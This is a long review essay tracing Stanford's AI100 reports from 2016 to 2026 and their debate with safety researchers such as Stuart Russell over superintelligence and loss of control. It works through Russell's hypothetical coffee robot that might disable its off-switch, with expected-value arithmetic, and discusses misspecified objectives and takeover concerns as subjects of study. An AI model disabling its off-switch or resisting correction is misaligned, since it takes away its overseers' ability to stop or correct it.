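Russell argues that we can't count on a smarter robot to notice its makers' mistake and correct its own goal. He cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His example is a self-driving car, which won't spontaneously start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17, however much better it gets at driving.

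Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on AI100's panel, attacked this idea most directly. He argued that a program smart enough to subvert human society to achieve goals people had set would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that the program may understand the problems perfectly well but has no reason to avoid them if its objective doesn't account for them.

Russell's argument is logically stronger, because a machine can know what people want without acting on it. But Brooks's point has some practical value for people trying to build safe machines. A machine that understands what people want has the information its makers would need to give it a better objective, though they would still have to find a way to make the machine use it.

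Evidence from existing systems was thin. Russell's main example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which companies train to maximise clicks. He argues that it learned to change people's preferences to make them easier to predict, which pushed them towards extreme views, and he blames it for much of the decade's political turmoil. The blogger Scott Alexander liked the book but doubted this. In his *Book Review* (2020), he cites recent studies which found that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers and might do the opposite, though he adds that older versions of the software may have been worse. Russell's example shows how a simple objective could go wrong, but it is weak evidence that one had already done so on the scale he describes.

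Russell thinks the problem can be solved by designing machines to try to achieve what people want, while remaining unsure what that is, instead of pursuing a fixed objective. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell explains that this uncertainty should make machines easier to control and more likely to defer to people.

Suppose the coffee robot believes there is an 80% chance that its plan is what its owner wants, worth one point, and a 20% chance that the plan would do serious harm, worth minus ten. Suppose also that the owner knows which is true and will switch the robot off if the plan is harmful. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, its expected score is 0.8 minus 2, or −1.2. If it leaves the switch alone, it scores one point in the good case and zero in the bad one, for an expected score of 0.8. The robot therefore has a reason to let people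 stop it. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, and it weakens if the owner often presses the switch by mistake.

Somebody also has to decide which human preferences the robot considers possible. Alexander gives an example from the book in which a robot learns that a person values paper clips at 80 cents, when the person actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence will teach the robot this if it never considered the possibility. But if it considers every possibility, it can't learn anything beyond what this person wanted at one particular minute. According to Alexander, Russell admits that there was "no working example" of a system that solves this.

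The argument is about machines that pursue an objective single-mindedly and are capable enough to outmanoeuvre people. Neither description fitted the specialised systems in the panel's eight domains very well. In 2019 it was an open question whether general AI would fit both. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that it would, but the panel had given no reason for doubt.

### The case for the panel

In 2018 Grosz and Stone defended the report without naming Russell or Tegmark. They appealed to the panel's policy of discounting extreme positions in favour of the judgement of "the people at the heart of technological developments in AI".

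This is a sensible policy for a short report to the public. Readers who know AI mainly from films need to hear first what existing systems can and can't do. Giving equal space to every prediction would have left them as confused as before. The panel also applied the policy to both sides, and was equally sceptical of people who promised that AI would soon solve everything.

A weakness of the report is that the panel's members had to decide which positions were extreme. Their expertise in what robots and learning systems could do made them good judges of how near general AI was, but it gave them no special knowledge of what a machine far more capable than people would do. Nobody had that knowledge, and the panel could have told its readers so.

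Grosz and Stone's remark that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction" was true of 2018, though it sounds as dismissive as the sentence on superhuman robots. Earlier in the article they explain that the report concentrates on specialised systems because generalised intelligence is "much further from realization". This position is more cautious than the panel's because it allows that generalised intelligence could still be realised. Their list of ten of the report's most important messages includes neither the claim about superhuman robots nor the finding on threats to humankind.

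Critics of Russell's book indirectly supported the panel. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute reviewed it for Nature and was not convinced that "a 'second intelligent species'" would ever arrive, according to the Wikipedia article *Human Compatible*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised the book in The New York Times. Russell had put the burden of proof on the panel, and Leslie's doubt puts it on Russell. Neither side could prove its case, which is a good reason to avoid the word "impossible" and not to treat superintelligence as certain.

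The reviewer for Physics Today had a different complaint, contrasting the dangers of superintelligence with "more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice". Someone could accept all of Russell's arguments and still make this complaint. People were already losing bail hearings and job applications partly because of faulty software, and they needed help before researchers could settle what might happen in 2060.

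### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

James Moor observed that people mostly agree about values and disagree about facts. This only partly fits the debate with the safety researchers, because the two sides almost entirely agreed on the fact the public cared about most, when superintelligence would arrive. Russell wrote in 2019 that superintelligence was quite unlikely in the next few years and would need several breakthroughs first, and Etzioni and the panel would have agreed.

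The panel and the safety researchers did disagree about whether superintelligence was possible at all, and most of the fellows in Etzioni's survey did not share the panel's view. The two sides also disagreed about whether a very capable machine would be hard to control. That question matters more than the date, because if control is easy, nobody needs to prepare, however soon the machines arrive. The panel did not discuss it, though Brooks and LeCun did elsewhere, in their own names.

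The remaining disputes were about priorities, including whether public talk of danger does more harm than good. The panel feared that alarm would slow useful technology, and Etzioni spoke of fearmongering. Russell answered that accidents can damage an industry far more than warnings can. He noted that from 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the annual rate just before the Chernobyl disaster. Cost and other factors also contributed to that decline, but it is better documented than any example the panel gave of fear driving research underground.

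Even this dispute was partly about tone. The Seattle radio station KUOW interviewed Etzioni and Tegmark together after Musk had again called AI an existential risk. Both said the "Terminator" films were a poor guide to the future. Etzioni thought people were too afraid. Tegmark wanted people to pay more attention to the upside and to what sort of future they would like to aim for.

The other dispute was over how much work to do on control, and when. Russell ends his chapter with Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers hold the same position and differ only in whether they stress the need for calm or the need to start work. In the joke, both sides think that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary aspects of the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research.

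The joke describes Etzioni and Russell fairly well, but it understates the gap between them. A couple of people is very little for a problem that Russell considered possibly the most important facing humanity and had founded a research centre to work on. AI100's panel had not specifically asked for such work.

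## The second report, 2021

On 16 September 2021 a new panel of seventeen published AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who studies how machines learn from rewards, chaired the panel. It concluded that it was "now urgent to think seriously about the downsides and risks" of widely used AI, whereas the first panel had seen "no cause for concern". But the new panel mostly meant harm that AI was already doing, such as discrimination and disinformation. The report's answer to the question about the most pressing dangers of AI has two sentences about loss of control.

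### A wider panel

In response to complaints about the first report, the Standing Committee funded two workshops in 2019, chosen from more than 100 proposals, to bring in people from the humanities, the social sciences and law. One was about predictions of human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The other was about AI in caring for people, and how gender and working conditions affect that care. Each workshop produced a question for the panel to answer, so it had been decided before anyone joined the panel that part of the new report would cover present-day uses of AI.

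The committee had grown from seven members to thirteen, with more expertise in ethics and social science. Stone now chaired it, and Horvitz had left in 2019. The committee called its charge "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions". The panel started work in mid-autumn 2020 and never met in person because of the pandemic.

Littman told Stanford HAI that almost half the panel were social scientists. Its members included the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the psychologist Steven Sloman, and several people trained in both law and a social science. Four of the seventeen worked outside North America, up from two in 2016, although all four were in Britain, Japan or Australia. Julie Shah was the only member of the first panel to return.

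The panel was hardly more varied on long-term risk than the 2016 panel. None of the biographies AI100 printed mentions work on controlling machines more capable than people. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto probably came closest. She studies how societies set and enforce norms, and had co-written a paper on regulating AI for safety. The panel also included Melanie Mitchell, who had criticised Russell's *Human Compatible* in The New York Times.

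### Twelve standing questions

Whereas the first panel had studied one kind of city and one date, the second answered twelve standing questions, which the committee hoped later panels would answer too, plus the two from the workshops. AI100 credits the idea of standing questions to Horvitz, who had remarked that it takes at least two points to define a line. The topics include the most important advances in AI, the prospects for more general AI, public opinion, the role of governments, and the most promising opportunities and most pressing dangers.

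The list of questions fixed a flaw in the first panel's method. That panel looked for the parts of city life that AI was most likely to affect, so it never had to write a chapter on general AI. From 2021 on, any panel that follows the list has to discuss general AI.

The question about dangers isn't entirely neutral, because it asks for the most *pressing* ones, and many readers will take that to mean the nearest. Russell's asteroid argument implies that a distant danger can also be pressing if people need decades to prepare for it. The panel evidently took "pressing" to mean near, since nearly all its examples had already happened.

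The 2021 report also had better statistics than its predecessor. The AI Index, an annual collection of data about the field, had grown out of AI100 in 2017. The panel used it to report, for example, that mentions of AI in the US Congress had risen more than tenfold in the 2017–18 session. An annual index is a good way to track things that can be counted, which leaves the panel more time for questions of judgement.

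### Military AI

The standing questions don't mention the military, and the first report had left it out altogether. The panel covered it in its answer on governments, with a case study of lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

For decades, dozens of countries had protected ships and bases from incoming attacks with guns that have an automatic mode, a limited form of autonomous weapon. The newer worry was drones that hunt particular people. Governments had debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013. Many smaller countries wanted a ban, while the United States, Russia and NATO countries generally argued that the laws of war already covered these weapons. According to AI100, only Belgium had passed a law on the subject.

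The panel set out both positions and recommended neither. Perhaps its members couldn't agree, since they included Toby Walsh, who had helped release an open letter calling for a ban, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on policy at the US Department of Defense. They did write that militaries would inevitably use more AI in training, logistics and surveillance, and that governments would need the expertise to make it safe and reliable. This seems inconsistent with another part of the report, where the panel criticises people who describe the course of technology as inevitable.

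### The prospects for more general AI

The panel covered general AI in AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*. It agreed with the first panel that no general AI existed, and wrote that machine-learning methods were "still far from producing fully general AI systems". The 2016 panel had said little more than that, but the new panel treated general AI as a goal that many researchers were pursuing and described their progress.

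It saw important progress on three abilities:

- *Learning without labels.* Most successful systems had learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. In self-supervised learning, the system has to fill in a missing part of an example. Given "I really enjoyed reading your...", it should learn that "book" is a likelier next word than "bicycle". The rest of the text supplies the answer, so nobody has to label anything.
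- *Learning many tasks.* A neural network that learns a new task tends to forget the old ones. Researchers had found ways to reduce this, for instance by switching parts of the network on and off.
- *Carrying knowledge over to new tasks.* Some researchers rewarded systems for exploring, or for finding out that they had predicted something wrongly. Such rewards are useful in any setting, whereas points for winning at Go are useful only in Go.

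The panel was especially hopeful about the transformer, a kind of neural network that can connect words far apart in a text. It worked on images and protein structures as well as language, and with a little retraining it could match the best specialised systems on difficult tasks. This goes against the first panel's main argument, that each application needs years of separate work.

The panel illustrated this well with the Go program AlphaGo, writing that the method that produced the Go player was general, "but the Go player was not". The first panel had looked mostly at products. Methods matter more for a forecast about general AI, because researchers can keep applying them to new tasks and combining the results.

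The AI100 panel said that AI still lacked common sense, which it defined as a vast stock of everyday knowledge, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to see that two situations are alike. The panel thought AI might never acquire these abilities, or become truly general, unless developers connected it more closely to the physical world.

This sentence is much better than the one about superhuman robots because it identifies an obstacle and a way around it, and researchers could test it by training systems on text and seeing what they fail to learn. In another answer, the panel called it an open question whether a system could learn how causes work in a complicated setting from text alone. But the panel gave no dates or probabilities, so readers could not tell whether it expected general AI in twenty years or two hundred.

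The panel noted in passing some evidence that might have helped it estimate dates: the performance of language models seemed to follow a power law as developers added data or made the models bigger. Under a power law, each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same fraction. If that fraction were a fifth, a thousandfold increase would leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of the original error. A developer could then predict roughly how much a larger budget would reduce the error. This was a reason to take fast progress seriously, though not a forecast of general AI, because nobody knew which abilities would appear as the error fell.

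The panel leaned the other way. It listed limits on computing power, data and model size, and wrote in AI100's summary of findings that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end". The first panel had made a similar prediction in 2016. ChatGPT, a deep learning system that relied on transformers and self-supervised learning, came out fourteen months after the second report.

Two other answers bear on superintelligence, though the panel didn't connect them with it. The panel's list of inspiring challenges included the "AI Scientist", a machine that by 2050 would choose its own research goals, run experiments and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Panel member Hiroaki Kitano had proposed this challenge in 2016. A machine that can do science at that level can presumably do AI research too, which is how I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins. The panel presented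 the AI Scientist only as a goal.

The panel also wrote that researchers increasingly saw intelligence as a property of groups. A group's performance depends less on its members' IQs than on how well they take turns and understand one another, and people rely on others for most of the knowledge they need in daily life. If so, a machine that outperforms any single person is still a long way from matching humanity. This is a fair objection to simple stories about one superhuman computer. But the panel added that machines can share data with one another very quickly. Groups of machines might therefore gain from the same effect.

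### The most pressing dangers

AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) begins with "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can solve any social problem. The panel worried that people would let software make decisions because they thought it was neutral, and that the software would repeat the prejudices in its data. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruiting tool in 2018 because it had learned from past hiring to rate women lower. An audit of another tool found that its two best predictors of success at work were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

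Courts and police were using similar systems. A study of one American city found that crime-prediction software pointed disproportionately to neighbourhoods with more poor and non-white residents. Judges were also using risk scores in sentencing. The panel feared that they would mistake a probability for a fact, even though the designers of one such tool had warned against it.

The most instructive example comes from medicine, where hospitals used an algorithm from the company Optum to choose patients for extra care. Its designers kept race out of the data but used each patient's predicted future cost as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same level of need. Suppose a white patient is predicted to cost $10,000 and an equally ill Black patient $8,200. If the hospital offers extra care to everyone above $9,000, only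 the white patient gets it.

Disinformation was the other main danger. Faked videos and automated accounts could spread false stories and make an opinion look more popular than it was. The panel thought this could make AI "a threat to democracy and a tool for fascism", which is the strongest language in the answer and has the least evidence behind it. The panel explained how criminals, governments or extremists might use the technology but did not estimate how many people had changed their beliefs or votes because of it.

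The examples of bias are better documented, but they show only that serious failures happen, not how common they are. The panel didn't rank its dangers by the number of people affected. But the bias failures occurred in real systems, while safety researchers in 2021 still had to argue largely from thought experiments.

### Where loss of control stands

Before it reached any of these dangers, the panel acknowledged that as AI systems become more capable and society relies on them more, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". The next sentence mentions new research on making AI less dependent on "explicit, and easily misspecified, objectives". For these two sentences, AI100 cites Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* and a progress report from Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

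This was a real change, because the first panel had cited no safety research. The sentence about objectives is also a fair summary of Russell's proposal. But the 2021 panel didn't explain how people might lose control, how likely that was or what to do about it. After a sentence on machines that can spy and kill at scale, it turned to the "many other important and subtler dangers at present", which take up the rest of the answer.

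The answers on general AI and on dangers don't contain the words "superintelligence", "existential" or "extinction", and neither addresses whether AI could one day threaten humanity. The answer on general AI covers only how to build it, not whether it would be safe.

Stanford HAI's press announcement overstated the panel's position. It said the panel foresaw no "dystopian scenario" of super-intelligent machines taking control of the world. The panel's answer on dangers does not contain that claim. The panel neither predicted nor ruled out a takeover, and it had called the loss of control increasingly concerning. In 2016 outside journalists had dropped the first panel's qualifications, but this time the exaggeration came from the university that hosts the programme.

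The panel came closest to arguing against the safety researchers in its answer on public opinion. It was pleased that people were "starting to move beyond Terminator and robot overlord fears", and it objected to stories in which AI and humanity fight for dominance. It argued that such stories hide the people who build and direct AI, and encourage the false belief that technology develops by itself and that nobody can steer it.

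That is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines are bound to win, but Russell did not. He argued that people would lose control of machines if they kept building them in a certain way, and that they could choose a better way. The panel's insistence on human responsibility is compatible with his argument.

Elsewhere in the report, the panel was much closer to Russell's view. It wrote that perhaps the most inspiring challenge in AI was to build machines that cooperate with people and make decisions "aligned with fluid and complex human values and preferences". It warned that research aimed too narrowly at benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, could lead away from that goal. In a footnote, the panel cited a result from economics that describes the same mistake as Russell's King Midas example: when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, rewarding those parts can make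 the work worse overall.

The panel added that people disagree about what is right, a difficulty missing from Russell's simple examples, such as the coffee robot with one owner. It thought it naive to look for a core set of universal values to build into machines, since even "do not kill" has exceptions that vary between societies. It wanted AI systems to be able to follow local norms as they change, and to justify their decisions to independent outsiders. Such disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to align a powerful machine with "human values", but it doesn't make loss of control less likely, since people with different values may still want to be able to switch the machine off.

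So the second report moved mainly towards present harms, and only a little towards the safety researchers' concerns. Those harms and concerns have more in common than the panel pointed out. The Optum algorithm predicted costs as intended, and the harm came from people using cost as a stand-in for illness. This was a badly specified objective of the kind the safety researchers described, in a system that hospitals were already using. The case supports Russell's claim that people often choose the wrong objective, but it gives no evidence for his claim that a capable machine would resist being switched off, because the algorithm had no way to stop anyone from correcting it.

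### The notes on the 2016 report

The committee had also asked the new panel to say what had changed since the first report. Shah led this work, and the panel attached dozens of short notes to particular words and phrases of the 2016 text. The two reports differ most clearly in how they describe AI's effects and what they recommend doing about them.

The first panel had written that AI was changing daily life "almost entirely in ways that improve human health, safety, and productivity" (AI100, *2016 Overview (Annotated)*, 2016). In *Prospects and Recommendations for Public Policy*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) had asked for rules that encourage innovation rather than "more" or "stricter" regulation. The table lists these and other passages beside the second panel's.

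| Subject | First panel, 2016 | Second panel, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects so far | Almost entirely good | Automated decisions are "a double-edged sword" |
| Public attitudes | Fear and suspicion will hold AI back | Building first and checking later has hurt vulnerable people |
| Bias | AI tools may help to remove human bias | Technical fixes can solve only part of the problem |
| Healthcare rules | Remove "overbearing" obstacles | "Slow down" AI for caregiving and require approval before sale |
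| Social networks | People may spend less time together | Misinformation and one-sided news |
| Jobs | AI will soon replace some workers, such as taxi drivers | Fears of widespread disruption were premature |

The note on public attitudes is the sharpest. The first panel had hoped that society would approach AI "with a more open mind". The second was "less sanguine about open-mindedness", because companies and governments had put systems into use before anyone knew whether they helped, and then found them hard to remove. The second panel was at least as worried about people who weren't careful enough with AI as about people who were too afraid of it, which the first panel had considered the tragic mistake.

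The panel took a similar view of trust. The first report had often treated trust as something developers must win from the public once a system is ready. According to the notes in AI100, developers should involve the people affected from the start, so that the system deserves their trust.

Requiring approval before sale is also a stronger measure than the first panel wanted for AI in general. It suits irreversible harm, because a regulator can stop a product before it hurts anyone. The second panel asked for it in caregiving, where a robot might deceive a patient with dementia or let relatives spy on the patient, but did not propose anything similar for very capable general systems.

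Not every revision made AI look more dangerous. The panel found no sign yet of large-scale economic disruption, and it called one of the first report's forecasts about self-driving cars "overly optimistic, in retrospect". It described the three policy recommendations of 2016 as "great suggestions". It also wrote that the two reports broadly agreed about regulation, since both favoured well-informed rules and opposed badly informed ones. That understates the change, because almost everyone holds that view, and the panel admitted in another note that it had put much less emphasis than the first report on removing obstacles and more on oversight.

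In a note on long-term control, the panel wrote that the first report's mention of systems "compatible with human cognition" reminded them of the title of Russell's book. They explained that Russell meant powerful systems whose objectives fit human values, while the 2016 authors probably meant, more practically, machines that work well with people. They suggested that the solution to "keeping powerful AI systems under humanity's control" might begin with building AI to assist people rather than replace them.

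This idea has some merit, because a person who takes part in each decision may catch mistakes. But it depends on companies wanting to keep that person. In its answer on opportunities, the panel reported several studies in which people working with AI did no better than AI alone. Where that is true, an employer can save money by removing the person, which also removes the safeguard.

The panel did not annotate the first report's boldest statements. It did not comment on the finding that AI was no imminent threat to humankind, although it annotated the phrase "potentially profound positive impacts", which comes soon afterwards, writing that it remained "similarly optimistic". It also did not comment on the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible, although it annotated the sentence just before that claim and one that comes three sentences later.

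The panel's silence doesn't prove that it agreed. It used notes where comparing the reports was illuminating, and the second report made no claim about superhuman machines to compare. But the second report's answer on general AI gave readers good reason to doubt the 2016 sentence, and the panel could have said so in a short note.

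## From ChatGPT to the third report, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within six months, the founder of AI100 and the chair of its first panel had signed different public warnings about AI, for different reasons.

### What AI100's leaders said after ChatGPT

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Peter Stone, who had chaired the 2016 panel, signed it. He told Wired that he didn't agree with everything in the letter and wasn't personally concerned about existential dangers. The speed bothered him because people had barely begun to learn what ChatGPT was good for, and how others might misuse it, when its successor arrived.

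Horvitz took almost the opposite position, telling Fortune that he would rather see research speed up than stop for six months. But in May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In 2015 Horvitz had called the risk of losing control of AI "very small and far in the future". His signature doesn't prove that he had changed his mind, because a small risk of extinction can still deserve priority, as Russell and colleagues had argued that same year with their insurance argument. Still, the 2016 report had no sentence like the one he signed, and its readers would hardly have expected AI100's founder to sign it.

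Horvitz, Stone, Vincent Conitzer and Sheila McIlraith wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* in April 2024 as the founder and leaders of AI100. The paper lists ten priorities for AI research, policy and practice. They thought the next several decades might be a turning point for humanity, comparable to the industrial revolution. They regretted the growing divide between researchers who study AI's short-term effects and those who study its long-term effects, and called both kinds of research critically important.

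This is a more balanced position than either of the first two panels had taken. The 2016 panel had dismissed the long-term worry in a few sentences, and the 2021 panel had given it two sentences. The position also brought the people who ran AI100 close to the programme's starting point, Horvitz's 2014 memo, which listed loss of control alongside privacy and law.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist on the first panel, remained sceptical. In a 2023 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he told people to calm down about GPT-4. When a person does one thing well, we can usually guess what else they can do. Brooks thought people were making the same guess about chatbots, where it doesn't work. He argued that a language model is good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is different from what the answer should be. Brooks was applying to a system that could talk about anything much the same reasoning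 that the 2016 panel had applied to specialised systems.

His objection was a good one in 2023, when chatbots often invented facts. It has less force where a computer can check the answer, since a proof that only sounds right will fail the check. Brooks's other main doubt is about robots, and progress in language and mathematics doesn't answer it. In a 2025 essay he argued that humanoid robots won't become dexterous by learning from videos, because human hands depend on a sense of touch that videos don't record.

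Melanie Mitchell, a member of the second panel, was also sceptical. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and Yann LeCun argued against Max Tegmark and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio that AI research does not pose an existential threat. So AI100's contributors disagreed publicly about a question that neither report had discussed at any length.

### The third panel

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. The report is mainly about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired a panel of twelve (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, The Next Web, 2026). The members included the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker; Toby Walsh, who had also served on the second panel; and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's leading textbook with Stuart Russell.

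The third panel was smaller than its predecessors, and a much larger share of its members worked outside North America, at least five of twelve compared with two of seventeen in 2016. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026), an announcement from one member's institute, lists three who work in Germany: Lucie Flek in Bonn, Iryna Gurevych in Darmstadt and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Wooldridge worked in Britain and Walsh in Australia.

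The panel answered the same twelve standing questions as the second panel and added two longer studies, one on geopolitics and one on scaling, the practice of building AI systems with ever more computing power and data. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the notice for Wooldridge's talk at Stanford on 18 November, lists some of the topics the panel covered: reasoning models, AI agents, the international contest over computing power and data, and the disputed evidence on jobs.

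At the end of the talk, Wooldridge returned to the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why people in the field had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The study's standing questions make this kind of check possible. The 2021 panel had reported that language models improved according to a power law as developers made them bigger, but it gave more weight to deep learning's limits and suggested that its dominance might be ending.

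The third panel summarized its findings in twelve takeaways, which Smith (2026) prints in full in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. In the last one, the panel writes that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today, and that if the pace continues, the next five years should "surprise us just as much".

### From specialised systems to general-purpose tools

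The first panel saw no sign of "general purpose" AI in 2016. Ten years later, in a statement that Constantin quotes, Wooldridge said that since 2021 "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to "an everyday reality".

The two panels may have meant slightly different things. A tool is general-purpose if people can use it for many kinds of work, as they use a chatbot to translate a letter, plan a holiday and find a bug in a program. It still falls short of general AI if it does many tasks passably and fails at many others.

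But even the weaker kind of generality overturns the first panel's main argument, that each application takes years of separate research and careful construction. Developers trained one model on a huge range of text, and its users found applications, such as holiday planning, that nobody had spent years building into it.

The systems also did very well on many tests. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), several models now match or beat human experts on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year. These results show that general-purpose tools had come much closer to general AI since the 2021 panel called it "still far" off. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model could replace a programmer, though, because much human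 work lacks the clear questions and markable answers of these tests.

The third panel says AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, fields that people had believed to be beyond its reach. It also says AI is transforming science, and cites the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry as recognition of this. The chemistry prize is good evidence, since half of it went to two researchers at Google DeepMind for a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The physics prize is weaker evidence, because John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won it for early, physics-inspired work on neural networks that helped to create modern AI, not for a discovery about physics made with AI.

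Neither prize went to anything like the "AI Scientist" of the 2021 report, because in both cases people chose the problem.

### Limits to scaling, and a proof ten days later

The third panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but thinks the approach is running into limits. As Constantin summarises the argument, developers are running short of new, high-quality data, and computing power for the most advanced models has become too expensive. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

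Under a power law like the one the second panel described, a developer might need about a thousand times as much computing power to halve a model's errors. If the first model cost $100 million to train, the second would cost $100 billion at the same prices. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce that cost, but a company that relied on size alone would soon run out of money. Data has a harder limit, because a developer who has already used most of the good text on the internet can't collect a thousand times more.

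The alternative, which the panel calls inference-time compute, is to use more computing power when the model answers a question instead of when developers train it. A model can work through a problem in many steps, try several approaches and discard those that fail. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, the model has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 500.

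This works only if something can pick out the correct attempt. In mathematics, a computer can do it if the model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, in which a program checks every step. If a model writes 500 business plans, there is no such checker, and somebody has to decide which are any good. Reasoning models should therefore improve fastest in mathematics and programming, and more slowly in work where mistakes take years to show.

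The Next Web headlined the story "Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road". The headline is accurate about scaling, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI itself is nearing its limits. The panel wrote that the frontier was shifting towards reasoning, and it expected more surprises.

One arrived ten days after the report, on 20 November 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by 26 November Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

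The proof refutes the idea that limits on data and cost had stopped progress. The AI Index had already rejected that idea earlier in 2026, when Stanford HAI headed its first finding "AI capability is not plateauing". The proof doesn't refute the panel's view of scaling, because Claude's ability might come from a bigger model, better algorithms or more time spent reasoning, and we can't tell which from the proof alone.

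All three panels foresaw limits to the dominant method. The first two were too pessimistic about what the method would do next, so the third forecast calls for some caution. But the third panel has a better case, because it names specific inputs that are scarce or expensive and says what will probably replace them. Its forecast is also easier to check, since it will be wrong if developers keep getting most of their gains from larger training runs until 2031.

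### The money

The third panel also warns that spending on data centres and chips has surpassed that of earlier booms and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water. The chip maker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025. Yet the panel could not find AI's economic effects in national statistics or in companies' returns. It concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way," a sentence Constantin quotes.

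This seems to conflict with the finding that AI is transforming whole industries, but both can be true. A company may need years to reorganise its work around a new tool, and national statistics miss benefits that people get for free. Benchmarks measure what a model can do at a given time, while profits depend on who uses it, for what, and how much it costs to run.

AI companies' finances matter to anyone worried about losing control of AI. If investors lose patience, laboratories will have less money for the largest models, and safety researchers may gain some time. But companies under pressure to recover their spending may deploy systems before testing them properly. The takeaways include the fear of a financial bubble but not what either outcome would mean for safety.

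The first panel had worried that a frightened public would turn against AI. A backlash has come, but much of it is against data centres. In the week before the report appeared, according to Constantin, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People who vote against a data centre may be thinking about their electricity bills or their water, and the panel's aim of correcting misunderstandings from films would have done little to address those concerns.

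### The dangers the third panel chose

The second panel identified biased decisions, misplaced faith in technology, and disinformation as the most pressing dangers. The first risk in the third panel's takeaways is cybersecurity, which the panel describes both as a major area for the abuse of AI and as an area in which "powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". The first description is about criminals and governments who use AI to break into computers, while the second is about harm done by the AI system itself.

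The 2016 panel thought AI systems were unlikely to choose by themselves to hurt people, and turned straight to misuse by people. The third panel separates the two dangers and takes both seriously, although it hedges the second with "possible" and "might". Constantin notes from the report that AI systems have already found serious security flaws in code. This ability helps whoever uses it first, whether a company fixing a flaw or an attacker exploiting it.

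The reports' treatment of military AI has changed the most. The first report left the subject out because it focused on cities, and the second described both sides of the argument over autonomous weapons without taking one. The third panel calls military AI "a transformative force in active conflicts" and says the subject had been hypothetical until recently. That is an exaggeration, because the Asilomar panel had discussed autonomous weapons in 2009, and three members of AI100's first Standing Committee had signed the 2015 letter calling for a ban.

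The third panel goes further than the second on disinformation. It writes that AI-generated pictures, sound and video have ended a century-old assumption that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy. People faked photographs long before AI, and courts have always been able to ask where a recording came from, but a convincing fake used to take skill and time. Now almost anybody can make one, which also makes it easier for a politician caught on a genuine recording to call it a fake.

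Two of the panel's takeaways concern who makes decisions about AI. In one, the panel finds that AI is reshaping billions of lives, yet the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy it. In the other, it finds that governance is fragmented, with little agreement among states, and that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security.

The Financial Times took up the first point on 18 November in *The Dangers of AI 'Handoverism'*. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the piece presents the report's argument that deploying AI is a collective choice, not a technological inevitability, so society has to stay in the loop. The second panel had also objected to talk of inevitability. The first panel had mostly hoped that the public would keep an open mind about what experts built, and placed much less weight on letting people decide what to build.

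National security makes international agreement harder, because a government that regards AI as a weapon will be reluctant to show rivals what it has. A small number of American and Chinese organisations now develop the most advanced systems, and the AI Index finds that the performance gap between the two countries' models has effectively closed. When rivals are that close, each has reason to fear losing the lead if it slows down for safety. Nate Soares of MIRI warned the White House about such a race in 2016. The third panel describes the conditions for one, but none of its takeaways proposes a treaty, a regulator or any other specific measure, whereas the first report ended with three recommendations.

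### Science fiction that is now emerging

Of the third panel's takeaways, the tenth comes closest to addressing loss of control and existential risk. The panel writes that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and, in the same sentence, calls for more attention to existing ethical concerns.

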